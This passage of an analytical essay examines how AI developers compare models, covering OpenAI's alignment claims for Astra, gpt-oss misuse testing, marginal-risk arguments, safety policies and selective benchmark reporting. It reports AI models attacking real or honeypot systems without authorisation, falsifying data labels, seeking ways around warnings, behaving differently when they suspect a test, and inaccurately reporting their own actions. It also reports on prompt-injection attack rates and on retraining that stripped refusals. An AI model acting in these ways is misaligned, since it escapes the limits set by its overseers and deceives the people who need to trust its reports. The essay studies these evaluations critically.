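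AISI also reported that Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. AISI saw this as a reason for some doubt about its result, since a model that attacks only targets it knows to be fake is less worrying. But it noted that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting against real systems. It was running further experiments on this. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to.

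### Low rates in a model that suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look better than it is. Apollo Research, which had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days, raised this objection. In a simulated research project on AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra falsified none in the 20,000 control runs, where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

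Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", because the testing period was short and Astra often mentioned being evaluated. Astra did so in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at its second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at maximum effort.

Some arithmetic shows how much suspicion would be needed to explain the result. Suppose Astra behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, which happens in a share *a* of runs, and otherwise misbehaves at rate *u*. The tester then sees

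$$\text{observed rate} = (1-a)\,u$$

With an observed rate of 0.17% and *a* at 41.1%, *u* is 0.29%, still far below Sol's 36%. Astra would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to be as bad as Sol in the rest. The suspicions Astra voiced therefore can't account for the improvement, and unvoiced ones could do so only if Astra almost always suspected a test.

Apollo's conclusion therefore looks a little too pessimistic about how Astra compares with Sol on this one task. It is more persuasive about alignment in general, since the calculation can't show how Astra would behave in untested, higher-stakes situations.

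OpenAI found the same tendency in its simulation of Codex traffic. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also showed Sol pairs of transcripts, one original and one simulated, and asked which was real. Sol wrongly picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

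### Whether OpenAI fixed the cause or the symptoms

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, was not reassured by the zeros. In a comment quoted by the AI publication Transformer, Greenblatt argued that rates falling from high to almost nothing suggested OpenAI was playing "whack-a-mole", covering up specific problems instead of correcting the "underlying misaligned drives". On this view, a model can learn that certain acts are forbidden and still have the tendency that produced them.

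The results in the system card partly fit this explanation:

| Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Looking for a way around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Unintended outcomes in office tasks, without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in simulated Codex tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

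The behaviors that fell to zero are the ones closest to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents communicated through a message board and attacked outside systems. Behavior in more ordinary work improved less. One innocent explanation is that the model has better judgment, which would help most in clear cases. Attacking infrastructure without authorization is plainly wrong, while the right response to an access error is often debatable.

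In its September 9 revision, OpenAI responded to the suspicion that it had trained Astra for the test by saying it had not built honeypot training environments to target this evaluation or reproduce the incident. OpenAI does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions when it trains the model on other tasks, and it describes the honeypot as a check on whether the effect of that training carries over. It had also written two of its other tests after training ended.

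This is a good answer to the charge of training on the test, but Greenblatt's objection is broader, and the published results can't settle it. Training that penalizes unauthorized actions could teach a model to respect limits, or only to avoid violations that developers are likely to catch. Either would produce good scores on tests where violations are easy to catch. AISI's 12% is some evidence that the training did not carry over completely, though the evidence is weaker because Astra often had doubts about the simulation.

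OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, which The Next Web called an important qualification to the alignment claim. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised at the launch that the company would "withhold scaling" if its ability to monitor alignment declined beyond a certain level. Transformer objected that OpenAI had not said what that level was. It also reported that two OpenAI employees had publicly said they were seriously worried about developments related to Astra.

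Transformer called the claim that Astra is the world's most aligned model irresponsible, because OpenAI knew that the most important evidence for it was questionable. It also acknowledged that the system card has extensive results suggesting that Astra is better aligned than earlier models. Both judgments are reasonable, because they concern different claims. There is fairly good evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol, although AISI's test is a serious exception. Only the computer-use row supports the claim that Astra is the most aligned model in the world.

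### OpenAI shelves the next Astra

On September 28, less than four weeks after the launch, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but does not name them.

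The new model had improved in one respect. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports Jain as saying it had less "model laziness", meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Jain described a trade-off between safety and other goals. Persistence is useful to customers, but a model that keeps trying after meeting an obstacle has more chances to bypass one it should have respected.

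Mint presents AISI's finding as support for the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, but AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra. That model was already on sale, and OpenAI was still calling it the world's most aligned model earlier that month.

A company loses sales and publicity when it shelves a model, so OpenAI's decision is better evidence that it takes its alignment tests seriously than anything in a launch post. It also shows that OpenAI can get an unfavorable result from its own tests and act on it. But Jain described the decision in terms of a required standard and the previous version's results, and the published accounts mention no comparison with Claude or Gemini. A model could pass or fail such a standard whatever its rank among its rivals.

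OpenAI released its next Astra model in November. The opening of *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasizes professional work and cost, and compares the new model with Claude Fable 5.2 on both. In it, OpenAI says it believes GPT-6.2 Astra is "the best model in the world for scientists". Unlike the opening of the September launch, it does not call the model the world's most aligned.

### What a worldwide ranking would require

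Anyone ranking models by alignment must first decide which behaviors count and how much each one matters. One such behavior is resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI's system card gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks, in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% of the time against Sol. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's, while Claude Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic used. The comparison is rough because the attacks and safeguards differed, but it suggests that Opus 5 resists prompt injection better than Astra does. Astra did better in the computer-use test, so which model is "more aligned" depends on the weight given to each result.

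A developer could avoid deciding how much weight to give each behavior by showing that its model is at least as good as every rival on every important one. To do this, OpenAI would have to fill in the blank cells of its table and add columns for the missing companies.

The tests would also need to be written by someone with no model in the ranking, and finished after all the models had been trained. AISI comes close, since it already tests several companies' models under common conditions. Its real incident also shows why a ranking needs more than a count of failures. Two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI's models did better than others without the number of runs each company's models had.

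As models improve, testers need more tasks to tell them apart. OpenAI's 54,218 tasks were enough to distinguish a rate of 0.063% from one of 0.135%. To distinguish 0.063% from 0.08%, testers would need about 190,000 independent tasks for each model. Running OpenAI's simulation on rival models would also be difficult, because the company would have to send its internal work to competitors.

Testers would also have to use the same conditions to measure each model's awareness of being tested, which requires reading the model's reasoning. Apollo could not make this comparison even between two successive OpenAI models, Sol and Astra. It had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

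## OpenAI's gpt-oss: rivals' models as the measure of acceptable risk

A developer can argue that its model adds little risk by showing that just one rival model already available is about as dangerous. It doesn't have to outperform every rival, as it would to call its model the world's most aligned. OpenAI made this argument in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. These are open-weight models, like Meta's Llama 4, so OpenAI can't monitor how people use them, block a dangerous request or take the models back.

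In *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that attackers could not train the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. High is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and in biology it means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

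### The worst version of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests behind those answers. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to misuse, because attackers can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it would not answer, while a version that OpenAI had retrained for misuse scored above the experts' score of about 20%.

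The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own training tools to produce one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for cybersecurity, neither of which OpenAI released.

OpenAI's researchers compared the biology version of gpt-oss with o3, the company's own closed model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what a determined user might get from the model by bypassing its safeguards.

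| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against rivals' open models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, multiple choice | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published lab procedures) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | Lower | Significantly higher |
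| Four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with web search |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model that does worse than o3 should also be below High. Gpt-oss mostly did worse than o3 on OpenAI's own tests, but about as well on SecureBio's. The gap between the two models is therefore less certain than the paper's summary implies by stating simply that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3.

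In cybersecurity the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, which did as well or better on every test. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. They also considered an attacker who keeps trying, and fitted this curve to the share of problems solved within *k* attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 1 this is the formula for independent attempts, and a smaller α means that repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges, though the number is rough because it is an extrapolation. An attacker searching open-source code for weaknesses might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would attract attention.

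### The comparison nobody ran

An attacker who can retrain gpt-oss can also retrain DeepSeek R1. To find out how much risk gpt-oss adds, a tester would need to compare retrained versions of both. Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss, because they lacked the capacity to retrain every rival.

This omission worked against OpenAI's case, which makes its conclusion more believable. Retraining the rivals would probably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss look less exceptional.

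Most of the improvement in the biology version of gpt-oss came from its no longer refusing and from web search. The researchers had already used jailbreak prompts to get answers from the rival models, so those models mainly lacked web search. The researchers partly made up for this with DeepSeek by testing a Perplexity research product that appears to combine R1 with a browser. The retrained gpt-oss scored only a few points higher than that product.

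OpenAI's statement that another open model already scores "at or near" gpt-oss on most tests comes from a different comparison. That comparison used the released gpt-oss without web search, the closest match to the rivals' test conditions. It fairly compared the models as downloaded but did not test the worst case.

The statement also compares gpt-oss with whichever rival did best on each test. As with Llama 4's private variants, the best of several scores is partly luck. A score near 50% on ProtocolQA's 108 questions has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so the top score among three equally good rivals would on average overstate their ability by up to 4 points. That could hide a real gpt-oss lead of the same size.

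TroubleshootingBench is the strongest evidence against OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI built it from procedures that experts had used in their own laboratories and that nobody could find online, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers. Both the released and the retrained gpt-oss significantly outscored the rivals. With only 52 questions, a lead usually has to exceed 10 points to be significant, so this one was probably large. Models also fell furthest short of experts in practical troubleshooting, so progress there is more worrying than another point on a test of knowledge. OpenAI could reply that gpt-oss still scored below o3 and may have benefited from web search.

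### What the outside reviewers could judge

OpenAI showed an early draft of the study to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent.

They did influence the study. METR (2025) reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, and that OpenAI fixed the test and reran every model. OpenAI also added training material closer to ProtocolQA, which made its simulation of an attacker more demanding. METR considered ProtocolQA especially important because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's other three biology tests. A model's failure on ProtocolQA could therefore determine whether it counted as High.

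METR's main complaint was that OpenAI would not explain what counts as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't disclose them or the reasoning behind them. An outsider can check that gpt-oss scored below experts at finding errors in lab procedures, but can't tell what score would have led OpenAI to rate the model High.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to threshold-related differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions. OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted,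 while METR counted 8.

### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's case for release combined a claim about absolute risk, that gpt-oss could not reach High, with a claim about marginal risk. The marginal-risk argument can be written as follows:

1. A developer should judge a release by the harm it would add to what would happen without it.
2. People who might misuse the new model can already get others that are about as useful to them.
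3. If the developer withheld the new model, those people would use one of the others and do about as much harm.
4. Releasing the new model therefore adds little harm.

Suppose attackers always use the most capable model they can get, and let *H*(*c*) be the harm to expect when that model has capability *c*. If the best existing model has capability *c*₀ and the new one has *c*₁, the release adds

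$$\Delta H = H(\max(c_0, c_1)) - H(c_0)$$

This is zero whenever the new model is no better than the best existing one, however dangerous both may be.

The best defense of the argument is that if an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding gpt-oss protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool.

The defense depends on premise 2, and whether a model is "about as useful" as its rivals depends on more than test scores. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models may also differ in how easily people can retrain and run them and in how often they hallucinate. A model with the same score as its rivals could still attract more attackers if it were cheaper or more reliable.

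OpenAI can monitor o3's users and close their accounts, so a closed model is not a true substitute either. The comparison with o3 therefore helps show how capable gpt-oss is, but only the comparison with open-weight models is relevant to premise 2.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI cited their results as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. Gpt-oss might have looked like a bigger advance if OpenAI had assessed it a few weeks earlier, before those two models came out.

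The main objection is that small increases add up. Suppose five developers each release a model 10% more dangerous than the last. Each can truthfully say that its release adds little, but together the five raise the danger by about 61%, because 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61. The last column shows scores on an invented test, which start at 40% and rise at the same rate.

| Release | Increase over previous model | Increase over original level | Test score |
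|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | – | – | 40.0% |
| First | 10% | 10% | 44.0% |
| Second | 10% | 21% | 48.4% |
| Third | 10% | 33% | 53.2% |
| Fourth | 10% | 46% | 58.6% |
| Fifth | 10% | 61% | 64.4% |

Measurement error makes the problem worse. If the test has 108 questions, like ProtocolQA, the difference between two neighboring scores has a standard error of almost 7 points. Each step is smaller than that, so five developers in a row could report no significant difference from the previous model, even though the fifth release would be 3.7 standard errors above the original level. By then the models would also have passed OpenAI's 54% expert baseline for ProtocolQA.

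Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI anticipated this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that "a series of open-weight releases" does not gradually push capabilities to High or to Critical, the threshold above High.

A defender of the marginal-risk argument can reply that no single developer causes the total. If the other four will release their models regardless, a developer that holds back prevents only its own 10%, or nothing if the next release overtakes it. The arithmetic is right, but the reply assumes that developers decide independently. OpenAI used the Qwen and Kimi releases as part of its justification for releasing gpt-oss, which suggests that they don't.

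The harm a release adds should then include the harm from other releases it makes easier to justify. Suppose each release has a 50% chance of leading another developer to release a similar model it would otherwise have held back. The first release then results in an average of two releases, counting itself (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so its effect is about twice what its developer counted. This is the strongest form of the objection, because someone making it can accept premise 1 and dispute only how narrowly developers measure the harm.

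A fixed baseline would stop the drift. OpenAI already uses one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California and EU law. One of the framework's biological and chemical risk levels depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic similarly defines one of its weapons thresholds relative to what people could do with the best AI models of 2023. Measured from a fixed year, the fifth release in the table is 61% more dangerous, regardless of how dangerous the releases before it were.

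However, a developer can't use a fixed baseline to judge whether withholding a particular model would help. By the standard of 2021, an ordinary chatbot may count as dangerous even though dozens of similar ones exist. A developer would need to measure both how much the overall risk has grown since the baseline and how much its own new model would add.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is less careful

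In April 2025, four months before gpt-oss, OpenAI had added a clause about competitors to its policy on severe risks. The clause covers a rival that releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area, on several conditions. It must:

- rigorously confirm that the rival has done this;
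- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the change;
- keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the new version came out. Many readers will have seen only the shorter wording in OpenAI's announcement, that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The next sentence sets stricter conditions than that phrase suggests. OpenAI has to announce any change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

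They have two weaknesses. The condition about overall risk is itself a marginal-risk test, with the same problem of a moving baseline. The least careful developer also sets the limit. If safeguards could be scored out of 100 and OpenAI stood at 90, a rival's release at 40 could allow OpenAI to drop to 41. Another developer with the same clause could then do the same, leaving both far below where they started, though still above the rival.

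OpenAI did not need this clause for gpt-oss because it had found the model was below High. The clause would also be hard to apply to an open-weight model, since a developer can't promise that its safeguards will stay more protective once users can remove them.

Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions outside the framework's clause on competitors. When the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews these decisions, judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. The conditions in the clause on competitors, such as a public announcement, do not apply to this factor, so a rival's release can influence a decision without OpenAI formally lowering any requirement.

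In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, after the Hugging Face hack and after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level, and it still linked to the April 2025 announcement as its current policy. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement since, so the clause on competitors seems to remain in force.

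### Anthropic's promises depend on what rivals do

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective since July 8, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of other companies from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

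Anthropic's reason is a version of the marginal-risk argument applied to a pause in development. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

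The policy's appendix on competitors commits Anthropic to following the industry-wide recommendations, which are stricter than its own plans, when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, allows it to relax its own requirements if a rival is careless.

Anthropic's approach gives competitors a reason to be careful, because their restraint would bind Anthropic too. But Anthropic has to decide when it is "confident" about other companies' conduct, and a developer that wanted to avoid the stricter obligations could always find a rival whose conduct it doubted.

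The change may be smaller than it looks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of Anthropic's staff points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about such limits is better than keeping promises that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would make the baseline for safety policies move as it does for models.

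Anthropic now also publishes regular Risk Reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says these are meant to be candid even when a model poses a serious absolute risk but adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Reporting both absolute and marginal risk would make the argument much easier to check, because readers could see the total rise even if each model added only a little.

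### "Similarly safe" models under the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice allows a different kind of comparison. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

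Under this chapter, a company must normally have independent evaluators test its model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions, which apply if the company can't find a qualified evaluator or if it can demonstrate that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply with the Code. The second exception requires comparable benchmark results and other similarities, such as in architecture. A company whose model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" is also exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

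The Code therefore requires the reference model to meet a safety standard, whereas OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss required only that the rivals' models be available and about as capable. A dangerous model that anyone can download would support a marginal-risk argument, but it could not serve as a reference model under the Code.

The Code also limits which models a company can choose for comparison. Usually only a model's developer has information about its design, so most companies will have to compare a new model with their own earlier ones. An open-weight rival is easier to examine, but someone would still have to show that it complied.

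Drift is possible here too if a company can use one "similarly safe" model as the reference for the next. Small differences could add up until a new model differed greatly in safety from the one that outsiders had tested. Requiring a full evaluation of every reference model would prevent this.

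## Why developers make some comparisons and leave out others

In every case so far, a company chose which tests to run, which rivals to include and which results to publish. Economic theory suggests that this freedom should benefit the company little. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their products for free, and buyers know this, nearly all sellers will do so. Those with the best products will do so to stand out, and the rest will follow because buyers will assume that a seller who proves nothing has a poor product.

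### When silence stops being bad news

Suppose models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own score. If nobody publishes, buyers assume that every model scores 50, so every developer above 50 publishes. Buyers then infer that a silent developer scored below 50, and they guess 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then publish too, and this continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

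Companies often behave differently. In 1998 the US National Restaurant Association opposed a rule that would make restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. The rule would have made little difference if diners already assumed the worst about any restaurant that didn't display one.

The argument fails when buyers don't notice what is missing. Let a share *s* of buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, while the others assume that a silent model is average. A developer with score *t* gains nothing either way when

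$$t = s\cdot\frac{t}{2} + (1-s)\cdot 50 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{100\,(1-s)}{2-s}$$

Developers that score below a threshold, *t*, don't publish their scores. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half the buyers are attentive enough to notice a missing score, *t* is 33, so a third of developers publish nothing. A reader has to be very attentive to notice what a launch table leaves out, because the developer could have included hundreds of benchmarks.

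Buyers also need to know that the developer has a result to hide. OpenAI published no honeypot score for Claude when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and readers can't tell whether it ran that test on Claude. If buyers think there is a 50% chance that a developer ran a given test, developers with scores below about 41 will stay silent even when every buyer is attentive, because buyers can't distinguish them from developers that have no result to report.

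Another assumption is that buyers can easily check a published score. Buyers can't rerun FrontierMath, because its problems are private. Even when a test is public, they may not know how the developer ran it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's finding that developers rarely disclose many of the settings that affect results.

Finally, buyers may disagree about which results are good. A high refusal rate could reassure a school but put off a chemistry company. A developer that doesn't know which kind of buyer is reading may prefer to leave the figure out.

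### How to fill a table with wins

Suppose two models are equally good, and a company runs both on 20 unrelated tests. Each test is a coin toss, so the company's model wins ten on average. The chance that it wins at least eight is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20} \approx 0.87$$

The company can then publish an accurate table of eight tests, all of them wins. The rival can usually do the same, because in 74% of cases both models win at least eight tests.

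A slightly worse model can often fill the table too:

| Chance of winning each test | Chance of at least 8 wins in 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 87% |
| 40% | 58% |
| 30% | 23% |

Real tests overlap, which makes the trick a little less reliable. If the 20 tests fall into five groups of four, and whichever model wins one test in a group wins all four, the 87% drops to 81%. But a company can also run more tests, and a model that wins 10% of the time will win about 15 out of 150.

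A company can report its results selectively without intending to mislead. Each team that runs tests may set aside a poor result because it suspects a fault in the test harness, but accept a good result without checking it. A reader who knew how many tests the company had run could correct for the selection, but launch posts seldom include that number. Meta's private testing on LMArena had the same effect, except that Meta was choosing among models instead of tests.

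### What developers report

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. In 36 cases, the developer had helped create a benchmark that it used on its own model, and OpenAI had created ten of its own.

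Some of this variety is to be expected, because the 139 models include image, audio and video generators, which need different tests from a chatbot. But developers also described the same test in different ways. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as a test of programming. Others listed it under headings such as "reasoning", and xAI once used "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

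A reader comparing two models from their developers' reports will find few tests in common. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) gathered 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores cover 10.3% of the possible pairings of configuration and benchmark, or about 15 benchmarks per configuration. If developers had picked tests at random, two configurations would share one or two on average. The real number is higher because some benchmarks are popular. Artificial Analysis chooses the tests itself, and the scores that Lin and Lin took from it, on 14 benchmarks, cover 64.2% of the possible pairings for 605 configurations.

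The unraveling argument seems to work fairly well for the most popular benchmarks, because readers notice when one is missing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers report results on tests such as GPQA and SWE-bench Verified. They even keep using tests with known faults. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 launch announcements came after that estimate.

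The same report has a matching table of seven leading models' results on nine benchmarks for safety and related topics, such as bias, resistance to jailbreaks and help with cyberattacks. Most of the table is empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the benchmarks. Stanford HAI points out that developers do test safety internally but seldom publish results on tests that other companies also use.

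Safety is even harder to find in the announcements. Baack and colleagues wrote that none of the 231 benchmarks they examined dealt with safety or bias, and they gave prompt injection as an example of what was missing. This is slightly overstated, since Anthropic's launch material for Opus 4.5 that November included a chart comparing its prompt injection results with rivals'. Baack and colleagues also left out system cards, where most safety results appear. But their finding is about what companies choose to advertise, and one chart in a year of launches does little to weaken it.

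*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) graded 186 reports that developers had released with their models, including system cards. It scored them from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reports averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.64. The gap overstates the difference in care, because outsiders choose which topics to study and are unlikely to score zero on a topic they chose. The decline in developers' reporting over time is harder to dismiss, because companies had already shown that they could publish this information. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest, and developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

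Interviews with developers in the same study help explain why. One said of environmental impact that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". This makes sense only if readers don't treat silence as bad news. But there were only ten interviews, and the study's seven topics don't include weapons or loss of control.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations? (2025)* found that developers' reports on chemical and biological risks differed widely, and that many didn't explain in detail how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model. Without that explanation, a low score may mean that the model is harmless or that the testers didn't try very hard. Some of the missing details would be easy to add, such as the number of questions or how well human experts do.

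### What a company gains from a good comparison

Customers are the most obvious audience for these comparisons. In interviews for *More than Marketing?* (2024), everyone who worked with models used benchmarks to compare them, but few took a score as a measure of what a model could do for them. Showing a model's score beside a rival's is therefore more useful to the seller than showing it alone.

Buyers may still be paying for a difference they won't notice. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done (2026)* followed programmers who switched to a newer model with better benchmark scores and compared their work in the seven days before and after its release. They did not get more done, and five other upgrades gave the same result. The paper suggests that the older models could already do most of the work programmers gave them. But a week is a short time to learn a new tool, and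 other studies have found gains from better models. One found that tasks took about 8% less time for each year of model progress.

Research on ordinary advertising helps explain why companies name competitors. In a 1997 meta-analysis in the *Journal of Marketing*, Dhruv Grewal and colleagues found that comparative advertisements attracted more attention and made people more inclined to buy, but that people found them less believable. A new brand has the most to gain from comparing itself with the market leader, because the comparison puts the two in the same class. A leader that names a smaller rival gives it free publicity. On this account, xAI had more reason than OpenAI to draw up the AIME chart in 2025.

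Launch claims also reach investors and job applicants, so a company that is raising money and trying to keep its researchers needs to look competitive. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported in April that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, partly to stop its researchers from leaving for ByteDance and Tencent.

A planned stock listing makes a good ranking more valuable, but a company that sells shares to the public must also tell investors about its risks, including those it would leave out of a launch post, and can face legal claims if it doesn't. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was preparing for a listing that spring. According to Transformer, SpaceX reportedly warned in its filing that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexual images that Grok had made without people's consent.

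The cost of testing a rival's model properly is a weaker explanation for blank cells than it might seem. At the prices of ARC Prize's highest-scoring runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3, testing five competitors' models with both of its harnesses would cost about $225,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Engineers' time is scarcer in the weeks before a launch. Getting the best results from an unfamiliar model takes a lot of that time, and doing so raises a competitor's score.

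### Why safety comparisons are rarer

Developers can compare the safety of their models only if they agree on what counts as safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* argues that capability tests describe what a model can do, while safety tests involve a judgment about what it ought to do, which depends on who is using it and for what. For example, the knowledge that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help a poisoner, so two companies that agree on the answer to a mathematics problem may still disagree about whether a model should have answered a question about toxins.

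*Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with five people who build safety tests. They said it was hard to get human graders to agree with one another, and they were unsure what to do about the gap between a test and real use. If two graders disagree on 10% of answers, a 3-point lead over a competitor means little.

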